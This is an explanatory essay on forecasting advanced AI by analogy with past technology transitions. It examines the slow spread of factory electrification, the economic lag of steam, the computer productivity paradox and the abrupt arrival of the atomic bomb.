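# Forecasting advanced AI from past technology transitions

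## What is being forecast, and what counts as a precedent?

People who forecast artificial intelligence often argue from earlier technologies, and their forecasts depend a good deal on which one they choose. The first factories to install electric motors gained little until their owners reorganised them, so a forecaster who starts from electric motors will expect AI to change the economy over decades. One who starts from the atomic bomb will expect something more like a shock, in which experts say a development is impossible and then it happens.

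Computer scientists have made both arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on his joint work with Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades", and he compares AI to factory electrification. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Stuart Russell (2014) uses nuclear physics as the precedent. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as moonshine. The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. Russell concluded that an expert can call something impossible and be proved wrong by a new insight within hours, rather than centuries.

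Narayanan and Russell are mostly addressing different questions about the speed of AI. Narayanan is talking about how long a technology takes to spread through an economy once it exists, and Russell about how suddenly a missing idea can turn up, so both could be right about the same machine.

### Date, abruptness and spread

Forecasts about advanced AI (a loose label for systems well beyond today's) have at least three different targets, and people often switch between them in the same argument.

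The date being forecast is the year when some capability first exists. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, for example, Tom Davidson estimates the probability that a machine able to do virtually any human cognitive task will exist by the end of 2036.

Abruptness depends on the path leading up to the date. The strict term for an abrupt change is a discontinuity, meaning a single step that puts a measured trend ahead by many years of progress at its previous rate. If a test score has been rising by one point a year, one new system that adds twenty points is a discontinuity, but forty releases that each add half a point over a single year are not. The distinction matters because some of the people who expect the fastest progress expect no discontinuity at all. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving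 itself in a loop, leading to a profound jump in capabilities. Yet it says its model contains no discontinuities, because the curve is steep but smooth.

Forecasts can also address how fast effects spread. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through its possible users, such as households getting telephones, as distinct from its invention or improvement. An account carried by the technology publisher O'Reilly puts diffusion third in a sequence of stages. The last and slowest stage is adaptation, in which whole industries and sometimes laws have to change.

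Even with good data, people disagree about how fast diffusion is going. In a passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years. But most people used generative AI rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. AI diffusion looks very fast when measured by the number of users but fairly ordinary when measured by hours of use, and a precedent measured one way is no guide to a forecast measured the other way.

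The table shows which precedents people usually bring in for which target.

| Precedent | Target it usually serves | Where it gives little or no help |
|---|---|---|
| Factory electrification | How fast effects spread | When a capability arrives |
| The atomic bomb | How abruptly a capability arrives | How fast a technology spreads through an economy |
| The agricultural and industrial revolutions | How large the effects grow, and how fast | When, or how abruptly, any one invention arrives |
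| Earlier research fields with one ambitious goal | When a capability arrives | Abruptness and spread |

People tend to skip the right-hand column. No one could have used the history of factory motors to predict when an inventor would build the first motor. The bomb did not have to be adopted by thousands of firms, each with its own habits and old equipment, so its history contains almost no diffusion of the kind Narayanan has in mind. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor blur invention and diffusion when they move from the claim that impacts arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. Her reading of them may be uncharitable, but she is right that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a very strange invention can still spread slowly.

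A precedent can also be unclear about what it forecasts. The lag of "decades" is not fixed, since an IMF article (2025) finds that productivity gains from information and communication technology were much faster and larger than those from steam in its early years. "Effects" can also refer to several things that don't necessarily change together. The same article reports the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that output per worker rose in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated, so a mill owner and a mill worker would have given very different dates for when the benefits arrived.

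Some uses of history aren't forecasts. Much of the writing that compares AI with nuclear weapons is about policy, such as whether states might accept international control. The comparison can be informative about treaties even if it is useless for predicting when advanced AI will arrive. According to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers often base the comparison on the scale of the possible harm, but they also acknowledge large differences. AI is software rather than physical material, and private companies dominate its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear work from early on.

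### Which machine, and how large a change?

People who forecast advanced AI use two terms for what they are predicting. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A program that drafted contracts as well as the best lawyer but cost ten times as much would not qualify. Either a single system or a collection of narrower ones that together covered the same tasks would count.

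Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Software that took over much of the world's scientific research might qualify, but a very good translation app would not. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser says that most people who encountered the definition pictured something too small. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

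The term may still be imprecise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that, even with examples, it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to precipitate change "comparable to the industrial revolution". The term also makes dates ambiguous. An AGI forecast can simply date the arrival of a capability, but transformative AI is defined by a capability and its effects, so a date for it mixes arrival with diffusion. Two people who expect exactly the same events over the next thirty years could therefore still put the arrival of transformative AI in different decades. Muehlhauser's note clarifies that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full impact within its forecast period, only a decent chance that AI would by then have made that impact more or less inevitable.

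The older term, "general-purpose technology", comes from economics. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, reserve it for technologies that many industries use, that have room to keep improving, and that make research in those industries more productive. Their past examples are the steam engine and the electric motor. Electric power kept prompting new machines and factory layouts, whereas a light bulb raises output only until everybody has one. Technologies can meet these criteria to different degrees. Rousseau and Jovanovic (2004), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that electrification was more pervasive than information technology, but that information technology clearly improved more and spawned more inventions.

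Calling AI a general-purpose technology already implies which past technologies count as precedents. A technology transition is the passage of such a technology from its first working version to wide use, along with the economic and social changes that follow. These transitions can be long. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), for example, date American electrification from 1894 to 1930.

### Learning from other people's projects

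In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells the story behind the term "inside view". In the 1970s he led a team writing a school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years, though his own estimate minutes earlier had been as optimistic as his colleagues'. The book took eight more years, and the ministry never used it.

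The team made its first estimates from the inside view, reasoning from details of the case such as the number of chapters and how long the first two had taken. Fox based his answer on the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out. Those similar cases are called the reference class, and here they were other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. The base rate of an outcome is how often it occurs in the class. Here, the base rate of failure was 40%.

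Kahneman says it was surely a fluke that the outside view came so close in this episode. His general argument is only that a properly chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies, and the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is special about the case. For AI, much of the difficulty is in choosing the class properly. Fox could think of quite a few other curriculum teams, but nobody can name another field that set out to build a machine equal to the human mind and either succeeded or gave up. Davidson uses wider classes, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and he acknowledges that choosing such classes and relating them to AGI takes highly subjective judgment.

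Fox's list also had the failures in it. A list of famous technology transitions, by construction, does not.

### Thousands of cases, or two, or none

All of this is inductive inference, which means reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, we infer that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen every morning so far. Davidson starts from this example. The mathematician Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know about the universe is the record of past sunrises. The obvious method is to divide the number of sunrises by the number of days. After three days with three sunrises, this gives a probability of 100%, which is too confident for so little evidence.

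An insurer who covers houses against fire hardly faces this problem. There are many similar houses, and fires happen every year. The insurer can't predict which house will burn but doesn't need to, because the count of past fires includes those caused by faulty wiring, careless smokers and anything else nobody thought to list. If the count is off, next year's claims will show the error and the insurer can change the premium.

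Forecasters of advanced AI have few or no precedents. Changes large enough to meet the definition of transformative AI have happened twice in roughly ten thousand years, with farming and with industry. With two cases, an outcome's frequency can only be zero, a half or one, and a third case would move a frequency of a half to either a third or two thirds, whereas one more house fire barely changes an insurer's rate. AGI has no past cases, so simple division gives it a probability of zero for every future year. The same calculation would have given zero for every past invention until it first worked.

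Having few precedents makes a forecast less precise and also changes the kind of argument it requires. An insurer with many cases can rely on the count, but someone with two has to explain why they resemble the new case, in what respect, and through what mechanism. Giving that explanation means using the inside view again.

### Forecasting without precedents

There are other ways to forecast advanced AI, and *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Ege Erdil, 2025) describes the two main ones. One is to extrapolate AI's own trends. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked experts how far the field had moved towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years, and extrapolated from their answers to a timeline of a century or longer. The other is to model the problem from first principles. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^16 operations per second,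 combined that with the steady growth in computer power, and predicted human-level AI in 2029.

Erdil thinks extrapolation is often more reliable than reasoning from first principles for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but much less reliable for tasks it can't yet do. As evidence, he cites a 2016 table of important AI capabilities that has no entry for programming, mathematics or image generation. But first-principles estimates can be very uncertain, including his own. He estimates that finding an algorithm as good as the brain's could take anywhere from the amount of computation researchers have already used, probably 10^26 to 10^30 operations, up to 10^45. This range spans at least fifteen orders of magnitude, and he has to assume how the chances are spread across it to get a probability.

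Both methods also rely on induction. Hanson's works only if research over the next decades continues at the pace of the last two, and Kurzweil's works only if computer power keeps growing as it had before.

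## How long did electrification take to change the economy, and why?

Electrification is the standard example of a technology that spread slowly, and records of American factory power are good enough for historians to follow it almost decade by decade. Thomas Edison built central power stations in Manhattan and London in the early 1880s, and within a year, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, he was selling electricity as a commodity. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) says factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. In 1899, electric motors still made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that electricity lit only 3% of homes that year, and that both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half.

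The table sets Devine's figures for factory power beside the productivity indexes he takes from the economist John Kendrick, in which 1879 equals 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | over 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

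By 1919 factories were more than halfway through the switch to electric power, but productivity had improved little. Output per hour had risen by about 28% in twenty years, and output per unit of capital had fallen. In the next ten years output per hour rose by 72%, and output per unit of capital began to rise.

Economists often combine the two measures into total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital together. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Over the 1920s TFP rose by 76% in manufacturing, but by only 22% in the private economy as a whole and 14% on farms. So the usual figure of forty years is the time from the first power stations to a surge in factory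 productivity.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Before electricity, a factory typically had a single source of power, such as a steam engine or a water wheel. The engine or wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Belts also ran between floors through holes that let fire spread. The shafts and belts moved all day however many machines were in use, and Devine cites estimates that turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, work could stop throughout the building.

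The first factories to use electric power kept nearly all of this and changed only what turned the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the owners put motors in the basement near the old engines. One motor drove 1,200 looms through belts and shafts, and the work on the mill floor went on as before. Electricity was useful to the owners because it brought cheap power from a dam upriver.

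During the 1890s some factory owners divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. A manager could now shut down one department while another worked overtime, and a typical plant used 20% to 25% less coal. But the fuel for generating electricity was only about 0.5% to 3% of total production cost, so saving a quarter of the coal reduced the cost of the product by less than 1%.

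The large gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work moved through them. Removing the shafts also left room overhead for travelling cranes, and for skylights in some new buildings. Owners could build lighter, single-storey plants because the buildings no longer had to support heavy shafting. Machines ran at steadier speeds without belts, which had tended to slip, and a broken motor stopped only one machine.

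At an engineering meeting in 1901, Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised manufacturers' reports of these effects. He said output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The manufacturers who reported this were probably enthusiasts, and the figure may be too high, but it is far larger than anything they could have saved on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as the shafts.

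### Why the last step took so long

Engineers knew all this by 1901, but the surge came only in the 1920s, partly because unit drive needed much more motor capacity. The machines in a group rarely all work at full load together, so a shared motor could be sized for their average load plus a margin. A machine with its own motor needs one big enough for its peak load. Devine reports that the motors for unit drive often had five to seven times the total capacity of a single group motor, and in the 1890s most engineers advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines.

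Factory machines were also poorly suited to individual motors because toolmakers had designed them to take power from a belt. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for individual motors. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than direct-current ones, but their speed was hard to vary. This limitation mattered less once factories began buying specialised machines that did one job at a narrow range of speeds.

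The supply of power also mattered. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919 utilities supplied 57% of it, and small firms that could never have afforded a generator could buy power. Steam turbines had made large power stations cheaper to run, but David and Wright also credit politics, because utilities had largely escaped regulation by individual towns, which made it easier to build and finance regional networks. The real price of utility power fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917.

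The largest obstacle, in their account, was that the old factories still worked. Owners had already paid for the building, the engine and the shafts, so keeping an old plant cost them only its running expenses. To get the full benefit of unit drive, they had to pay for a new one. Many compromised by adding motors to their existing equipment, which gave them electricity without the new layout. In the 1920s investment was high and firms were building new plants anyway, so they could design them around the motors.

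This explanation is persuasive, but nobody collected comprehensive figures on how many factories used unit drive. The shares in the table count all electric motors, including those that turned old shafts, so they don't show the final switch to unit drive. Devine infers that unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War, based on debates among engineers, the design of machine tools and the date when utility power became widely available. In 1926 a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many jobs.

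### How much of the surge was due to electricity?

David and Wright test this more directly by comparing industries. Those that had electrified more of their power tended to have larger increases in output per unit of capital, and the correlation strengthened over the 1920s. This doesn't establish that electrification caused the increases, because an industry building new plants for some other reason would probably have ended up with both more motors and better layouts.

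David and Wright don't attribute the whole surge to electricity. Immigration from Europe had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, and then war and new legislation ended it. Relative to the general price level, industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade before. Employers had a strong reason to get more from each worker, so they raised their hiring standards and tried to keep the people they had. There were also many more high-school graduates, who suited factories where workers had to learn a succession of routines. Henry Ford's assembly methods were spreading at the same time. David and Wright think these developments reinforced one another, which makes it hard to say what electricity would have done alone.

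Economic historians also disagree about whether the growth had a common cause. The economist Arnold Harberger distinguished growth like yeast, which raises everything together, from growth like mushrooms, which appear in scattered places for unrelated reasons. David and Wright argue that this growth was like yeast, because TFP growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. Economic historians who have since reworked the American figures agree that the gains were broad, but they put TFP growth lower than earlier estimates did and reject the idea that a single dominant technology, such as electricity, caused it. Growth in every industry can come from one cause or from many separate ones, so the number of industries that sped up doesn't settle the dispute.

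British manufacturing followed a similar pattern, with TFP growth rising from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. Output per unit of capital also rose in every group of industries. Britain was late to build large regional power networks and put up most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories had essentially caught up with American ones in their use of electric power. Japan also moved through the age of steam unusually fast. David and Wright suggest that followers can copy a mature technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. If so, some of the American delay came from going first, and a forecaster shouldn't apply it to every later adopter. Even so, Britain never matched the American productivity growth of the 1920s, perhaps because it lacked the same supply of managers and trainable workers.

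### Steam was slower, for a different reason

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, and that even in 1870 mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power.

A technology can grow quickly and still have little effect on the economy while it remains a small part of it. Crafts uses growth accounting to measure what steam added to economic growth. One part of the calculation multiplies the growth of steam power per worker by the share of national income that steam engines earned. Steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year both from 1800 to 1830 and from 1870 to 1910. The engines' share of income was 0.4% in the first period and 2.2% in the second, so this part of steam's contribution rose from about 0.02 to about 0.09 percentage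 points a year.

Crafts then adds the saving from cheaper steam power and the contribution of railways, and gets the following totals for what steam added to the growth of British output per worker.

| Period | Contribution of steam (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

He concludes that steam had its major effect about 80 years after Watt's engine, compared with about 40 years after the first commercial power stations for electricity. These totals leave out spillovers, such as the benefit to firms of clustering in larger towns, but he thinks most of those also came after 1850, so including them would probably strengthen the result.

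Steam and electricity may not be two examples of one process. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, explains both delays partly by the need to reorganise, since steam meant moving workers into factories and electricity meant revamping production lines. Devine disagrees about steam. He says American manufacturers changed the design of their factories much less when they switched from water to steam than when they switched to electricity, and that they adopted steam mainly for reasons of cost, season and location.

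Steam was slow to change the economy mostly because the engine itself had to improve. Watt's version burned less than half as much coal as its predecessor for the same power, but water power was still cheaper for many purposes. High-pressure engines more than halved coal use again, but they needed better boilers first. Crafts (2004), in the journal version of *Steam as a general purpose technology*, says that steam realised its potential only when high pressure arrived after 1850. Electric motors, by contrast, were fairly good by the 1890s, but factories did not yet suit them. Both delays were long, but for different reasons. This gives some support for expecting a lag with the next technology, but much less for predicting how long it will last.

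### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the Solow paradox. Figures in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) suggest why it caught on. American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year between 1929 and 1966, but by only 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989.

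Some economists argued that the statistics were missing the gains from computers, and others that people had oversold computers. David had argued since 1989 that the change was real but would take decades, as electrification had. These explanations overlap because a long transition also brings premature excitement and new products that are hard to measure.

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts came to doubt that there was a paradox, and suggests that the real puzzle is why economists expected more from computers sooner. Using estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, he calculates that computing and communications technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per hour between 1974 and 1990. That is more than steam contributed in any period, and it covers the years when Solow saw no effect of computers in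 the productivity statistics. Part of the gap arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, but Crafts's rough figures suggest that this adds nearly 0.2 points, which would still leave computing ahead.

The surge that David hoped for arrived, at least for a while. Growth in output per hour rose from 1.54% a year in 1991–1995 to 2.43% in 1996–2001, and computing's contribution roughly doubled. This supports the analogy, though one case isn't much of a test. David and Wright, writing during the upturn, reported that computer use was growing at almost exactly the rate at which small electric motors had spread between 1899 and 1914, but warned that this was probably a coincidence. The history of electrification could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge had to follow or when it would come.

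*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes the lag more precisely. Suppose a factory pays its engineers to spend a year working out a new layout. The accounts record their wages as a cost but usually don't count the finished plan, a valuable asset, as output. Measured productivity therefore falls below true productivity. Later the new layout raises output, but the accounts don't count the plan as an input, so measured productivity grows too fast. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J. When the three economists adjusted American figures for this kind of investment related to computer hardware and software, TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level.

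The American factory productivity figures look like a J, with a long weak period before 1919 and a steep rise afterward. But productivity would also be weak if a new technology simply had little to offer. Ruling that out while productivity is still low requires independent evidence that firms are building up these unrecorded assets and that the assets are worth what they cost.

### Are the lags getting shorter?

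The delay before a major economic impact was about 80 years for steam, 40 for electricity and perhaps 20 or so for computers, but three cases with different kinds of starting point are weak evidence of a trend. Crafts dates steam from Watt's engine, and starting from the older Newcomen engine would add decades. He dates electricity from commercial power stations rather than from the first motor or generator. The delay also depends on the endpoint, since he puts steam's major impact about 80 years after Watt's engine and its peak impact about 100 years after it.

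*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covered far more cases and estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lags varied widely and were shorter for newer technologies.

This is better evidence that something has sped up, but it measures the time from a technology's invention to its adoption in a country, whereas the forty years for electricity run from the first power stations to a surge in productivity. American factories were using motors in the 1880s, so they adopted electricity early, and most of their delay came afterwards. Like other lists of successful technologies, this one also leaves out the failures, so the average is a poor guide to whether a new technology will spread at all.

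### Which parts of the delay could happen again?

Some of the delay had causes specific to electricity. Electricity needed power stations and a grid, and utilities had to win a political argument about who would regulate them. Firms also had to replace buildings and heavy machines that lasted for decades. A technology that runs on equipment firms already own could avoid much of this delay.

Other parts could recur with almost any general-purpose technology. A new technology starts as a small share of the economy, so its early effect on total growth is small even when it is growing fast. Old ways of working keep their advantage while they are serviceable and the replacement is expensive. Early buyers may also judge the technology by the wrong measure. Factory owners thought of a motor as a cheaper engine, so they spent years comparing coal bills before they found that its main value was in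 letting them move the machines. The comparison with AI depends on how much firms will have to reorganise before they get the main benefit.

Even if the same cause of delay recurs, it doesn't determine how many years the delay will last. David and Wright say the path of a new technology depends on business decisions and public policies that haven't been made yet, so nobody can predict it from the curve for electric motors. The forty years are also an average over firms that moved at very different speeds. The Keating Wheel Company built a new Connecticut factory in 1897 with its workshops in six separate wings, which would have been very awkward to drive from a single engine. A shoe factory in Maine was still using electric motors to turn its old line shafts in 1962.

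## Why do nuclear weapons and nuclear power give opposite lessons?

Physicists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, in December 1938, and the United States had a working atomic bomb six and a half years later. The same discovery led to nuclear power stations, but by 2000 the United States had only about a tenth as many reactors as officials had forecast in the early 1970s. A forecaster can therefore find good evidence in the history of nuclear energy that AI will arrive with a shock, or that it will fall short of the boldest promises.

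### The moonshine remark

Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing, which complicates Russell's account of the start of this story as an expert's mistake that a new idea exposed within hours. Rutherford was talking about experiments in which physicists fired beams of protons at atoms. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, quotes the report in *The Times*. Rutherford granted that one reaction might release far more energy than the proton had supplied, but said that on average nobody could expect to gain energy this way, because most of the protons miss. A report of the talk in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), signed only "A. F.", gives the warning about moonshine a single sentence. It also says that the neutron, discovered the year before, would certainly prove a very powerful tool for research.

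Rutherford may not have believed that atomic power was impossible. Backreaction cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and played the idea down because he feared it could lead to a weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people would release this energy before they had learned to live in peace. His motives are hard to establish now, but if Jenkin is right, his failed forecast was partly an attempt to discourage research.

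Szilard's idea relied on the neutron. A nucleus repels a proton, because both carry a positive charge, but a neutron has no charge and can enter it. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, one reaction would cause two, then four, then eight. About eighty doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard gave two accounts of when he had the idea. In one, according to BBC's *A Point of View*, it came to him as soon as he read the *Times* report on 12 September. In the other, he worried about the problem for weeks and had the idea in early October.

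Either way, he didn't yet have an element that would do it. He had found a gap in the case against atomic power, but nobody could show that Rutherford was wrong until more than five years later. The episode supports Russell's claim that a new idea can come quickly, but is much weaker evidence that the capability will follow quickly.

### What physicists expected from 1934 to 1945

Szilard took the possibility seriously at once. *New report* (Bensinger, 2015) summarises Katja Grace's finding that he secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934 and correctly predicted a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) names only one other person who thought of a neutron chain reaction before the discovery of fission, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau.

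Physicists produced nuclear fission in their laboratories for four years without recognising it. Enrico Fermi's team split uranium atoms in 1934 but thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking apart, but she had no proof and few people paid attention. Then Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory of fission within weeks. Within about a week of the news becoming public in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw that a chain reaction might be possible.

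People who saw the possibility didn't necessarily expect it to work. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes how the physicist Isidor Rabi took Szilard's idea to Fermi, who replied "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, Fermi said he meant there was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%, and Rabi objected that 10% was not remote.

The size of a bomb was even less certain. A chain reaction needs a critical mass, which is enough material in one place that neutrons hit other nuclei before escaping. In May 1939 Francis Perrin published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons with a casing that reflected neutrons back. No aircraft could have carried either. In February 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls considered a different design that used fast neutrons and almost pure uranium-235, a form that makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. They estimated that it would need a pound or two.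 The best estimate had fallen by a factor of tens of thousands in nine months, and it was now too low. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, although it would have worked with less than half that.

Physicists also disagreed about whether any country could produce the material. Niels Bohr said in 1939 that it would mean turning the United States into "one huge factory". In 1941 Britain's MAUD committee greatly underestimated the cost. Ord calculates that the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than 40 times the committee's estimate, and that the running cost per bomb was about 70 times higher than estimated. The committee did better on the physics, since the explosion at Hiroshima was only about four times as large as it had predicted. At its peak the American programme took about 0.4% of national income, which was a huge amount for an untested weapon but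 far less than Bohr's remark suggested.

The American government spent about $15 million in the first three years of official interest and $1.8 billion in the next three. The large commitment began in September 1942, before Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December. Lanouette's *Ideas by Szilard, physics by Fermi* ends with that event. The scientists still disagreed about what would happen at the first bomb test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Their guesses in a betting pool on the size of the explosion ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT.

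Precedent would have been little help at any of these stages. In 1933, a forecaster relying on the history of explosives would have expected only more slow improvement. After 1939, the useful evidence came from measurements, such as how many neutrons each fission released, and from calculations about uranium. An informed physicist in 1941 could use the inside view to estimate a bomb's power fairly well, but its cost much less well. Outsiders also had less evidence as the work advanced, because the Americans stopped publishing. Ord reports that Soviet physicists guessed in 1940 that a bomb project was under way because well-known names were disappearing from the journals.

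Hindsight also makes the outcome look more certain than it was. All five major powers in the war began nuclear programmes, and only the American one, with British help, produced a bomb before the war ended. Germany and Britain both mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons, and the Germans never discovered the error. A forecaster who knew that a bomb was possible could still have been years off about when one would be built.

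### The size of the jump depends on the measure

An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of pounds of TNT needed to match one pound of the explosive. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that this figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years. In 1945 it reached about 4,500 with Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

The jump from 2 to 4,500 is just over eleven doublings. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, found fewer than two doublings in the previous 1,100 years, so eleven more at that rate would have taken about 6,000 years. AI Impacts, the research group that ran her study of technological jumps, later estimated about 7,000 years in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. Other assumptions about the old trend still give more than 3,000. The exact number doesn't mean much, because the old rate of progress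 is calculated from a few scattered data points, but the bomb is an enormous discontinuity on any plausible reading of the trend.

The result is very different for explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts collected the following rough costs, in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more atomic bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
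| Average atomic bomb built by 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| Planned American nuclear weapons, 2013 | $400 |

On these figures, the first bombs were no cheaper than TNT for the same explosion, and were much more expensive counting the factories and research. The evidence is weak, though. The cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission what his bomb had cost, and the pilot answered, "About $25 million." The prices for ordinary explosives leave out casings and fuses, so they probably make those explosives look cheaper than they were. Nuclear weapons eventually became much cheaper per ton of TNT equivalent, but the table can't show whether that happened suddenly.

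An air force may also care more about the total cost of destroying a target than about price per ton. In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015), Grace notes that a nuclear weapon needs one aircraft, whereas the same destruction with ordinary bombs needs many aircraft and crews, which cost far more than the bombs. She generally expects progress to be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they will already have looked hard for small improvements. The bomb might be an exception, if it sharply cut the cost of destroying a city without a sudden change in the cost of an explosion. Nobody seems to have measured the cost of destroying a city, so "no jump in cost" is a safe claim only about the explosive itself.

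### Why was there a jump at all?

Grace lists four features of the bomb that could explain the jump: new physics, a threshold, a massive investment and late understanding.

The physics is the least controversial part of the explanation. Ordinary explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while nuclear ones release it from inside the nucleus. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace compared the energy per kilogram of different materials and found that the weakest nuclear fuel holds more than a thousand times as much as the best chemical one. Uranium could in principle release around 17 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. Fat Man released only a tiny fraction of this for its total weight, but still thousands of times as much as the same weight of TNT.

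But a better physical principle doesn't always produce a jump. Turbojet cars could in principle go much faster than cars with piston engines, yet Grace notes that the first ones to take the speed record beat it only slightly and then kept improving. She argues that critical mass prevented nuclear weapons from starting out weak in the same way. A nuclear explosion requires a minimum amount of material, and an amount just above that minimum already produces a very large explosion, so even centuries of small research budgets would have produced nothing and then a powerful bomb.

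A reader replied to Grace that small nuclear explosions are possible. The United States later built the Davy Crockett, which had a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT, and a bomb made from poor-quality plutonium can blow itself apart before it releases much energy. Someone else answered that the Davy Crockett was still very powerful for its weight, and that what matters is whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to make in 1945. It probably wouldn't have been, because the hardest part was obtaining the uranium or plutonium. Once they had it, nobody had much reason to build a weak bomb, so the threshold was partly economic. AI Impacts gives the chain reaction even less weight and attributes the jump mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

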